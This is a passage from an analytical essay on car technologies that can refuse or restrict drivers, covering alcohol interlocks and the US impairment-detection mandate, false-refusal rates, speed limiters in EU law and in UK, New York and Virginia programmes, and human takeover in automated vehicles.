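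NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes these interlocks as "proven effective" at preventing impaired driving by people with a previous conviction. Research has generally found that re-arrests fall sharply while the device is in the car and rise again after it is removed. Interlocks therefore do little to change drivers' habits, which is a reason to keep them installed for longer. These comparisons are weaker where drivers can choose between an interlock and losing their licence, because those who choose the interlock may be more cooperative.

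Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the American campaign group, reports that interlocks have blocked millions of starts. This total is a poor measure of how many crashes were prevented, because one determined person can produce several blocked starts in an evening, and some drivers will have taken a taxi or another car afterwards.

These refusals are easier to justify than the ones that annoyed drivers in 1974. A court or licensing authority has examined a particular person's conduct, that person could contest the finding, and the interlock is often milder than a driving ban. Some states have extended the approach to speeding, with speed limiters for repeat offenders. The National Academies' committee saw no compelling need to let regulators require seat belt interlocks for everyone, but it suggested that courts consider them for people with drunk-driving convictions or many penalty points.

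### The 2021 mandate

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, would require every new passenger car to check its driver for impairment. MADD campaigned for the measure, and its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023) supports it by citing about 1,000 deaths and 25,000 injuries a month from impaired driving. Ford's objection to the belt interlock has less force here because an unbelted driver mostly risks their own life, while a drunk driver also endangers passengers and strangers.

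The act allows two kinds of technology, or a combination of them. One monitors how a person drives to identify whether they may be impaired. The other detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached the legal threshold, 0.08 grams per decilitre in most of the country. Either must work "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, so a breathalyser that the driver has to blow into would not qualify. When a system detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

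The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* notes that the statute gives little detail and leaves most practical questions to the rule. Before the car moves, preventing operation can mean keeping it parked, which NHTSA thinks would probably be effective. Once the car is moving, the choice is harder, because stopping it in its lane may cause a crash. Congress did not define "limit", which could presumably include holding the car to a low maximum speed.

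There is no rule yet, although the deadline was 15 November 2024. The act allows up to three more years if a standard cannot meet the ordinary legal tests for car-safety rules, which include being practicable and stating requirements in objective terms. NHTSA (2024) opened the process in January 2024 with a request for information and received more than 3,000 separate comments. The timetable section of its February 2026 report gives no date.

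NHTSA says the technology does not exist in a usable form. Since 2008 it has worked with a car-industry group on two sensors, one that tests the driver's breath and one that uses light to measure alcohol through the skin. Some states have put the breath sensor in test vehicles, but drivers still have to breathe toward it. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. Cameras that monitor the driver are more common, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. The test methods are also unfinished. Manufacturers must be able to know in advance whether their cars will pass, so NHTSA has built a prototype machine that simulates a drunk person's breath.

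In January 2026 opponents in Congress tried to cut off the project's funding, but the House rejected their amendment by 268 votes to 164. The successor to the 2021 act, a long-term transport bill, would be a natural place to change the mandate, but Congress had not settled the new bill by November 2026. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) urged the incoming House to abandon the existing draft. The mandate remains law, but manufacturers still have no standard to comply with. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety may get the equipment into cars sooner, since it plans to count features against impaired driving towards its top safety award by 2030. That would give buyers a reason to want the equipment without requiring anyone to have it.

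The act describes equipment in the car that detects impairment and responds to it, and its definition of that equipment includes no signal from outside and no role for an official. Many drivers have heard instead that the government will be able to switch off their cars from 2027. *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* (2026) covered a mechanic's version of this claim. The claim is wrong about the mechanism, and also about the date, because there is no rule to take effect. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both rejected it in summer 2026.

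The worry behind the claim is more reasonable than the claim itself. Some lenders already disable cars remotely. A sensor that detects whether the driver has been drinking also produces a record that insurers, police and divorce lawyers might want, and a connected car could transmit it. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before proposing a rule. A ban on sending the result outside the car would address much of this worry without weakening the safety function.

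### How many refusals would be false?

According to NHTSA's report, Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. Drivers are impaired by alcohol on about 127 million of them, or roughly one in 1,800. For a rough estimate, suppose every car has a sensor that is right 99.9 percent of the time for both sober and impaired drivers.

The sensor would wrongly refuse one in every thousand sober trips, which comes to about 227 million false refusals a year. It would catch nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips and miss about 127,000. In millions of trips, the share of refusals that are false is

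0.001 × 226,873 ÷ (0.001 × 226,873 + 0.999 × 127) ≈ 0.64

So about 64 percent of all refusals would fall on sober people, although the sensor is almost always right. Sober trips are so much more common that a tiny error rate among them outweighs near-perfect detection among the rest. The result depends heavily on the accuracy:

| Accuracy in both directions | False refusals a year | Correct refusals a year | Share of refusals that are false |
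|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |

A car's refusal to start is more likely to be right than wrong only if accuracy exceeds about 99.94 percent. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come near 99.9 percent.

The agency gives a lower figure. It says that 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrongful refusals and missed drunk drivers, but it does not show its calculation. Applying a 0.1 percent error rate to all trips gives more than 200 million. The agency's figure may be lower because only new cars would have the equipment at first. If equipped cars made a twentieth of all trips, there would be about 11 million errors. The share of refusals that are false would stay the same if drunk drivers were as common in new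 cars as in old ones.

The 64 percent figure depends on several assumptions. The estimate of impaired trips dates from 2020 and relies on what people admit in surveys, so it may well be too low. If the true number were twice as high, 47 percent of refusals would be false. The calculation also treats drivers as either sober or impaired, whereas real sensors struggle most with people close to the limit. Refusing a driver at 0.07 is an error in law, but it still serves the rule's purpose to some extent, because that person drives less well than when sober. This error is less troubling than refusing someone who has drunk nothing.

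The most important assumption for the design is that the car tests once per trip. If it tested again after a refusal, and the second error were independent of the first, false refusals would fall from 227 million to about 227,000 a year. But the errors would probably repeat. A medical condition that makes a driver's eyes look unusual to a camera would still do so a minute later, and a drunk passenger's breath would still be in the cabin. If errors were spread evenly across drivers, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a false refusal about every eleven months for someone who makes three trips a day, which many people might tolerate. If the same drivers were refused repeatedly, most people would never have a false refusal, but a few would find their car nearly useless and need a different kind of test, such as a handset to blow into.

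The same arithmetic explains why interlocks work better for people with convictions. If, hypothetically, drivers in that group were impaired on one in fifty attempted trips, a sensor with 99.9 percent accuracy would be wrong in only about 5 percent of its refusals.

### Emergencies and the death toll

In 2023, 12,429 people in the United States died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30 percent of the country's road deaths. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helped cause 94 percent of these crashes and that the resulting deaths cost society about $165 billion.

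The most serious objection to a car that can refuse to start is that someone may need it to escape a wildfire or a violent partner, or to get a dying person to hospital. Better sensors would make the car less likely to refuse a sober driver by mistake, but they would not help in the case that Paul raised in the workshops on smart homes, where the only person able to drive had been drinking. A car with a perfect sensor would correctly detect the alcohol and refuse to start every time. That driver is more likely to crash, but the refusal could still lead to a death that a slow drive would have prevented.

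At 99.9 percent accuracy, an interlock would wrongly refuse to start a car about 18,000 times for every death in a crash with a driver over the limit. If it prevented all of those deaths, it would save lives on balance unless more than one false refusal in 18,000 killed somebody. That seems very unlikely, since most trips are errands and most people in danger can call for help or find another driver. No system would prevent every death, though. If it prevented a tenth of them, the threshold would be one in about 180,000, and deaths from correct refusals in emergencies would add to the toll. On these assumptions, the interlock probably still prevents more deaths than it causes, but by a much smaller margin than the drunk-driving death toll alone suggests. The arithmetic doesn't settle how much more a death caused by a wrongful refusal should count than one allowed by an override.

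An override could reduce the harm the system does in emergencies while keeping most of its benefit. Its use could be limited, like that of the emergency codes on some lenders' devices. The car would allow one start at low speed with its hazard lights on, and keep a record that the driver might later have to explain. Some drunk people would use the override to drive home from a bar, and some people would die as a result. With no override at all, however, many owners would look for someone to disable the system, as a third of them did in 1974, and it would then protect nobody on any trip. Congress wrote "prevent or limit", which seems to let NHTSA require an override of this kind.

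## Should a car let its driver exceed the speed limit?

A car that holds its driver to the speed limit is less restrictive than one that will not start, because the driver can still flee a fire, though more slowly. But it would restrict far more people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* cites a 2024 survey in which half of American drivers said they had exceeded a freeway limit by 15 mph in the past month. Lawmakers disagree on how much freedom to leave the driver. The European Union requires every new car either to warn a speeding driver or to hold the car back, but the driver must always be able to go faster. Virginia lets some convicted drivers exceed the limit by only 5 mph, for half a minute at a time.

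### How a car finds the limit and acts on it

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, from a digital map matched to the car's satellite position, or from both. A camera can pick up a sign meant for a parallel road or miss one behind a branch. A map can be out of date, or the satellite receiver can place the car on the wrong street.

When the car goes over the limit, the system can flash and beep, vibrate the accelerator pedal, make the pedal harder to press, or cut engine power so that pressing the pedal no longer speeds the car up. Only the power cut is a refusal. In *Executive Summary of Project Results*, a report on British trials, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) distinguished three forms of ISA. Advisory ISA only informs and warns. Voluntary ISA, a soft limit, controls the car's speed but lets the driver override it. Mandatory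 ISA, a hard limit, has no override.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) prohibits intelligent speed assistance (ISA) from affecting a driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must be able to switch ISA off, and it must come back on each time they start the vehicle. New models have had to include ISA since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024.

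The technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) let manufacturers choose between warning the driver and controlling the speed. If a car warns by sound, a light must flash first, within 1.5 seconds. The sound follows after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit, or after three seconds if it is 30 percent over. It must stop within five seconds "in order to minimise driver annoyance".

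A car that controls its speed must start to cut power within 1.5 seconds. The driver can override this by pressing the pedal harder, and the manufacturer may not make pressing it to the floor the only way. Drivers may choose that stricter setting to make it harder for themselves to speed. After an override, the limiter generally stays off until the car slows to the limit or enters a zone with a lower one. Nothing limits how long an override lasts, so a driver who keeps a foot down can ignore the system for the length of a motorway. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, calls power-cutting systems the most effective and best liked, but manufacturers may legally fit a system that beeps instead.

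The accuracy standard is a good reason for keeping the limit soft. To win approval, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 percent on each of three types of road. A car that meets this standard could show a wrong limit, or none, for 1,200 km of the 12,000 km someone drives in a year. Accuracy may be lower on real roads, because the standard applies only in clear weather and where signs are undamaged and visible. The system also doesn't have to account for limits that change with the weather or the time of day. A hard limit with this accuracy would make cars wrongly refuse their drivers on ordinary journeys, sometimes at motorway speed.

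### What drivers have done since July 2024

The EU rules should by now have produced better data on overrides than any trial. Manufacturers must report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched off, and the share with the limit overridden. National authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024, but the Commission does not appear to have published them. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the same EU regulation, gives the Commission until 7 July 2027 to evaluate the new safety systems, including their convenience for users.

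Surveys give a rougher estimate of how many drivers switch the system off. In January 2025 the British consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners and found that 46 percent of those with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time, mostly because they felt they did not need it. One driver's car showed a limit of 80 in a 30 mph zone. Britain has not made ISA compulsory, but in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a spokesperson for the motoring organization RAC expected manufacturers to leave it in British cars because removing it would add cost. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that among more than 500 German truck drivers, only 16 percent said they turned off ISA, while 56 percent turned off lane-keeping assistance. Heavy trucks already have a fixed top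 speed, and the EU rules suspend many ISA warnings near it, which may be why truck drivers mind the system less.

"Some of the time" could mean every trip or one trip a year, so the British figure does not show that half of these systems are useless. ISA turns back on each time the car starts, so a driver who wants to keep it off has to switch it off hundreds of times a year. The 1974 seat-belt interlock had no off switch, and a third of drivers reported that someone had disabled it.

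Some of the irritation comes from errors when the speed limit changes, which barely affect a car's score in the approval test. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for a little over 4,500 miles and recorded whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed, Auto Express reported. The MG was right for 91.3 percent of the distance, just above the EU threshold, but at only 74 percent of the changes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The best car scored 98 percent by distance and 90 percent at changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*.

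The two measures differ because a long stretch of motorway with one limit adds many correct miles but only one correct change. Drivers notice the changes because that is when a car starts beeping for no reason or fails to warn them at the edge of a village. Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham Research says their systems represent 10 percent of those in new cars. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, used to check speed assistance on a 100 km route. From 2026 it drives each model over 2,000 km in at least three countries, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, so manufacturers will have a reason to do better than the legal minimum.

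### The British trials

The fullest evidence on what private drivers do with an unmetered override is almost twenty years old. Carsten and colleagues fitted 20 Skoda Fabias with a limiter that ignored any demand for a speed above the limit. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the pedal to the floor, and it resumed when they dropped back below the limit or entered a new speed zone. Private motorists and employees who drove for work used the cars every day in and around Leeds and in Leicestershire. They drove for one month without the limiter, four months with it and one more month without it. The researchers collected complete data from 79 drivers.

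While the system was active, speeding fell on most roads. The system reduced the highest speeds much more than the average speed, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched it off. Some speeding remained even when drivers didn't override the system, because it reacted with a delay and cars could exceed the limit going downhill.

Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads, though for less than a fifth of the distance they drove there. They overrode it next most in built-up areas, where a car is most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Young drivers overrode it more than older ones, and men more than women. People who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others on 70 mph roads, but not in towns. Carsten and colleagues concluded that the people who stood to gain most from ISA tended to be the ones who overrode it, and suggested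 giving drivers incentives to comply.

This is a real weakness of a soft limit, but the overridable system still reduced speeding in every group, including the young men. The bigger doubt is that the private motorists had answered newspaper advertisements, so they were probably more open to the idea than most people. In a separate trial with a delivery truck, the one driver sped much less with ISA, even though he disliked it from the start, trusted it less as the weeks went on and would not have wanted even a voluntary version.

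By the end, 56 percent of the car drivers approved of compulsory use for everyone, and 54 percent were willing to have a voluntary system in their own car. They also became less likely to think speeding would get them to their destination sooner, and more likely to think it would make them feel good.

The researchers tested mandatory ISA only in a driving simulator, where 26 people followed slow vehicles along a rural road that sometimes widened to give them an overtaking lane. Voluntary ISA did not change how often they overtook, because they overrode it when they wanted to pass. With mandatory ISA, they attempted about half as many overtakes and completed 59 percent fewer. The overtakes they attempted were riskier. Drivers who strayed into the hatched area where the extra lane ended spent about a second longer there, and there were some signs that they cut in more sharply. Each attempt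 would have to become nearly twice as dangerous to cancel the benefit of making fewer. The experiment was too small to show whether that happened, and drivers who used mandatory ISA for longer might learn to judge overtaking better.

Carsten and colleagues also predicted crash savings, but for two possible futures rather than for each form of ISA:

| | Buyers decide whether to have ISA | Government requires overridable ISA, then ends the override in 2045 |
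|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes prevented, 2010–2070 | 10% (about 15,400) | 26% (about 43,300) |
| Largest yearly fall in fatal crashes | 16%, by 2070 | 42%, from 2045 |
| Benefits divided by costs | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The gap between 16 and 42 percent can't be attributed to removing the override alone, because in the second future every vehicle, including older ones, has ISA from 2045. The model also assumes that all of them then obey every limit, which is doubtful after the experience of 1974. The costs include the equipment and the speed-limit data, but not the extra time people would spend driving. The predictions support putting ISA in many more cars, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it should be a hard limit.

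### New York City's fleet

New York City has tested a stricter system on its own employees. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 city vehicles and school buses that had ISA with 270 that did not, matched as closely as possible by make, model, year and city agency. The device stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the limit, but did not brake. Drivers could not switch it off, but they could press a dashboard button to lift the restriction for 15 seconds in an emergency, during a malfunction, or when driving much slower than the traffic could be dangerous, such as when joining a highway.

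The researchers excluded driving more than 5 mph below the limit so that they counted only time when a driver could plausibly have sped. Before the city activated the devices, the vehicles spent 3.17 percent of this time more than 11 mph over the limit. Afterwards the share was 1.14 percent, a fall of 64 percent. In the matched vehicles, the share rose from 3.13 to 3.43 percent, so quieter roads or better weather cannot explain the fall.

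Speeding by less than 11 mph did not change. The city had chosen the 11 mph threshold partly to ease drivers into the system. It let them drive 31 mph in a 20 mph zone, which is 55 percent over the limit, but only 22 percent over the limit on a 50 mph road. Yahoodik and colleagues suggested that the city try a fixed percentage instead, because an extra 11 mph adds far more to a pedestrian's risk of death on a slow street than on a fast one.

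The city also fitted the device to vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. In 130 of these, speeding by more than 11 mph fell by 49 percent, while speeding by smaller margins rose slightly. This result is less reliable because it compares only the 30 days before with the 30 days after and has no matched control vehicles. A group picked for its bad record will usually improve somewhat anyway, as an unusually bad spell ends.

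Yahoodik and colleagues did not report how often drivers pressed the override button. The only count comes from New York City's own *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* (2023), which covers the first 50 vehicles. Their drivers had used the button about 600 times in 133,400 miles, or once every 220 miles. At 15 seconds each, that is at most two and a half hours of driving without the limiter in total. Use seemed to be highest in the first weeks, while drivers were trying the button out. In 2026 Keith Kerman, the official in charge of the fleet, said in Streetsblog's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* that drivers had rarely used it since.

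The New York figures show that a speed limiter with a 15-second override can still work in a supervised fleet, but not that drivers in general would seldom abuse the override. The New York drivers could already go 10 mph over the limit without it, they were at work, and their employer tracked every vehicle live and could tighten the settings of anyone who misused the button. The British drivers had none of these reasons for restraint. A commuter who is late for work in their own car might press the button much more often than the New York drivers did.

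### Speed limiters for repeat offenders

Several American jurisdictions now order speed limiters for people with a record of dangerous driving, much as courts order breath-testing interlocks after drunk driving. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the District of Columbia passed the first such law in 2024 and that Virginia was the first to start a programme. About 100 Virginia drivers have received a limiter after a conviction for reckless driving. Washington, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are setting up similar programmes, and ten more states considered bills in 2026.

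New York's version applies to New York City and is based on the car's record rather than the driver's. The city may require a limiter for any car that speed cameras catch 16 or more times in 12 months, which would cover an estimated 15,000 New Yorkers. Cameras identify number plates, so an owner could have to fit a limiter because of how someone else drove. Kerman said the people running the programme would have to decide whether dangerous drivers should get an override button at all.

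Virginia's device holds the car to the speed limit but lets the driver go only 5 mph over for 30 seconds, at most twice between switching the car on and switching it off.

| System | Where it holds the car back | What an override allows |
|---|---|---|
| EU cars with speed control | At the speed limit | Any speed, generally until the car drops back to the limit or reaches a lower one |
| British trials | At the speed limit | Any speed, until the car drops below the limit or enters a new zone |
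| New York City fleet | 11 mph over the limit | No restriction for 15 seconds |
| Virginia offenders | At the speed limit | 5 mph over for 30 seconds, twice per key cycle |

Offenders tend to choose the device when the alternative is a licence that only lets them drive to work. It costs the state much less than jail, and it may work better than suspending licences, since many people drive while suspended. These are good reasons to have the programme, but they do not show that the override is large enough.

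Some Virginia drivers have found that their device registers the wrong road. It may place a car on a highway with a 65 mph limit on the street beside it, where the limit is 35. The device cannot brake, but it prevents the driver from accelerating. This false refusal is dangerous because the car slows while the traffic around it does not. If the override adds its extra 5 mph to the limit the device has registered, it would raise the car's permitted speed only to 40. An override tied to the device's reading fails when that reading is wrong, which is when the driver most needs it.

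New York's fleet had the same trouble on stacked and parallel roads. Its managers corrected the map by hand in those areas so that drivers would not need the button. If drivers do need it, the button lifts the restriction completely. Virginia could copy both measures. It could also program the device to apply the higher limit whenever it cannot tell which of two neighbouring roads the car is on. An offender would sometimes be able to speed on the side street, but that is less dangerous than crawling along a highway.

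### Is half a minute enough in an emergency?

Virginia's allowance is often enough for overtaking. Suppose a driver needs to gain 200 feet to pass a truck doing 50 mph where the limit is 55. The driver would spend about 27 seconds on the wrong side of the road at 55 mph but about 14 at 60 mph, well within the 30 seconds allowed.

Virginia's override does almost nothing for a driver taking a badly injured person to hospital. Using both overrides in full gains the car 440 feet, or about five seconds. Without a limiter, the driver could cover 30 miles of empty rural road at 75 mph instead of 55 and save almost nine minutes. Few emergencies involve a drive like this. In a city, traffic and junctions leave little to gain from speeding, and an ambulance brings treatment with it. But where the nearest ambulance is half an hour away, nine minutes could decide whether someone bleeding heavily survives.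 Yahoodik and colleagues list the fear that ISA would prevent fast driving in an emergency among public misconceptions. The fear is mistaken about the European system, which a driver can override for as long as necessary, but it is correct about Virginia's.

The defence of necessity, which lets a court acquit someone who broke a law to prevent a greater harm, can sometimes protect a driver who speeds in an emergency. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, the accused must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must outweigh the one the broken law is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has plainly ruled it out, and people whose recklessness created the emergency cannot use it against a charge of recklessness. Courts usually also expect the danger to be immediate and to leave no reasonable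 lawful alternative, so a driver who could have waited for an ambulance may well lose. States differ on whether the defence covers ordinary speeding, which they often punish regardless of intent.

English law has a similar defence called duress of circumstances, which covers only threats of death or serious injury. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said he had driven because his wife was threatening to kill herself if he did not. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge had not let a jury consider the defence.

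The necessity defense protects a driver from punishment, but it does not help a driver whose car enforces the limit, because it does not entitle anyone to a car that can go faster. Virginia's legislators could answer that convicted drivers are a special case. Someone with a record of reckless driving is more likely to misjudge what counts as an emergency, and would often have lost the use of a car under the older penalties.

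A longer emergency override could answer most of this objection. The driver might get ten minutes without the limiter while the device alerted the court's monitoring service. The driver would then have to show that the situation met the tests for necessity, and the record of time, place and speed could support or disprove that claim. But a reckless driver could kill someone in those ten minutes. For a person convicted of racing through a town at 100 mph, a state could reasonably refuse the override or cap the emergency speed at 15 or 20 mph over the limit.

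The argument for a longer override is much stronger for the other people who drive the car. Virginia requires the device in every car that the offender has permission to drive, so a spouse with a clean driving record who shares the car may be limited to the same two half-minute overrides.

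## Who is in command of a car that drives itself?

A speed limiter restrains a driver who still steers and brakes, but when an automated driving system is on, there may be nobody in the car doing either. The owner picks a destination and software drives there, sometimes with advice from a worker in a distant office, on roads and in weather that the manufacturer has approved. Traffic law assumed that one person in the front seat made all these decisions and did the driving. Legislators now have to decide which of that person's powers and duties belong to the owner.

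### Who watches the road and who takes over

SAE International, a US-based association of engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1315* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, explains the levels. At Levels 0 and 1, the driver still steers, controls the speed, or does both. The higher levels differ in who has to notice trouble and who has to deal with it.

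| Level | Who watches the road | Who must take over in trouble | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, with or without a warning | It depends on the manufacturer, and the car may simply carry on into danger |
| 3 | The system | The driver, when the system asks | The car should bring itself to a stop |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system | The car brings itself to a stop |
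| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | The car brings itself to a stop |

Product names can hide these differences. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so courts treat the person behind the wheel as the driver. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla had broken state law by describing its systems as "full self-driving" and "autopilot".

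Engineers call the stop at the end of the table a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A stop can still do harm. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver might well have realized she was under the car.

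### How long people need to regain control

Levels 2 and 3 depend on a person who is ready to act, and people stop being ready once a system works well. In 2012 Google let employees use its self-driving cars for the freeway part of their commute. It told them to pay attention at all times and filmed them. Some turned away from the controls, one to look for a phone charger. The committee's analysis also describes a test-track study at Virginia Tech, partly funded by GM. Researchers gave twelve drivers a car that steered and braked for them, along with reading matter, food and a passenger watching a DVD. Over three hours, the drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The sample was very small and the researchers had supplied the distractions, but Google's employees behaved much the same way with no DVD in the car. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project,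 has said it will not release a Level 3 car because drivers might fall asleep.

When the system does ask for help, some drivers take much longer than others to resume control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to take over when nothing was urgent. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 580 feet in 6.1 seconds and nearly half a mile in 26.

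Drivers who get less warning before taking over from an automated car react faster, but not better. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. Drivers may also drive badly even with both hands back on the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a handover.

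These times matter for Level 3. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, which many countries apply, generally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after prompting the driver to take over before it starts an emergency stop. Most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took hold of the wheel within ten seconds, but the slowest took longer, and Merat's drivers needed much longer to steer steadily. Drivers may also respond more slowly on real roads, since the volunteers in the simulators knew they would eventually be asked to do something.

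Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to take over when the car needs them to. Trent Victor, then at Volvo Cars, and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders to look ahead and hold the wheel. The car then met a stationary object that it would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it. They had come to expect the car to deal with whatever was ahead, even though they had been told explicitly that the system had limits and that they were responsible.

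An unreliable system tires its driver in a different way. A study in *Frontiers in Psychology* that the California committee relied on found that Tesla's motorway system encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, while its system for city streets was so unpredictable that they had to stay tensely alert. There is probably no level of reliability between the two at which an ordinary person would supervise well for hours.

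Crash reports do not yet show how many people this hurts. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems in 2022, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Those counts are a poor measure of risk without the number of miles driven. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may miss.

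### When a steering wheel adds risk

A steering wheel lets somebody in a self-driving car step in, but whether it makes the car safer depends on how often people grab it when they shouldn't. Suppose, for illustration, that in a million trips the system makes ten dangerous mistakes that a person in the car could correct, and that an unprepared person succeeds half the time. The wheel then prevents five crashes. Suppose also that on one trip in a thousand someone grabs it needlessly, because they are startled, drunk or arguing, or have misread a safe manoeuvre. If one in a hundred of those thousand grabs ends in a crash, the wheel causes ten crashes, twice as many as it prevents.

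If a system makes a hundred such mistakes in a million trips, the same wheel would prevent fifty crashes and still cause ten. The case for the wheel therefore weakens as the software improves, because the software makes fewer mistakes for people to correct while people keep making their own. Nobody has good figures for how often passengers would seize a working wheel, so confident claims on either side are premature.

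The UN lane-keeping regulation already covers part of this question. A driver can take over by steering, but the manufacturer must set the threshold high enough that a careless nudge does not override the system. The car may also reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The car can therefore refuse a driver who is nominally in command. The case for allowing this is strong when the driver has just looked up from a film, but weaker when the system has misjudged the scene, since the driver may be steering around something the car has failed to detect.

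A pull-over button gives a passenger most of what an off switch would, without handing the steering to someone who isn't ready for it. The car's software still selects where to stop, which would have satisfied John, the workshop participant who did not want an off switch to work at 70 miles an hour. A steering wheel that unlocks only once the car has stopped would also let a licensed adult move a stalled car off a level crossing, or away from a fire that the software had not detected. Both depend on the car stopping when requested, and neither helps if the system fails at speed.

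### What different laws ask of the human

Legislators have used two broad kinds of control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on weapons and cars, and separates direct control, such as a person's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the machine's performance. Testing and design rules provide indirect control. The US military's 2012 policy called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons and relied heavily on testing to achieve this. The Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles dropped the assumption that a car needs a human driver, although many states still wanted one.

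The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, to which most European countries belong but the United States does not, originally required every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted driving systems that met UN technical rules, and accepted others only if the driver could override them or switch them off. Since July 2022, a further article has treated the requirement for a driver as met while an approved automated system is driving, as long as national law also permits it, so countries can now allow cars that nobody can override.

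Germany has passed one law for self-driving cars with a driver and another for those without. Its 2017 amendment to the road traffic act lets a driver look away while the system drives, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals or when the need is obvious. The driver must also be able to override or deactivate the system at any time. A 2021 amendment allows cars with no driver in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate the car remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and if the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the car must refuse it and stop safely. The car's keeper must make sure that somebody does the supervising. A private owner could in principle arrange that, but a bus company could do it much more easily.

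Remote supervision can involve less control than the term suggests. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who only gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the software decides how to move. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to UN talks on weapons, which said that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends exercises little judgment, however much control they formally have. This point applies equally to remote assistants.

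Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in relieving the person in the car of responsibility for the driving. When an approved system is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company that obtained the approval answers to the regulator instead. The user must still take over when the car signals them to with enough notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If no one in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government planned to bring the scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have had no chance to test it.

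American states regulate drivers, and their rules have differed widely. For decades, New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel. Texas decided in 2017 that the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator for traffic offences, whether or not that owner is in the car. This rule is easy to apply to a robotaxi company that owns both the car and the software. But a private buyer usually owns the car and has only a licence to the software, so a lawyer could argue that either the buyer or the manufacturer was the operator.

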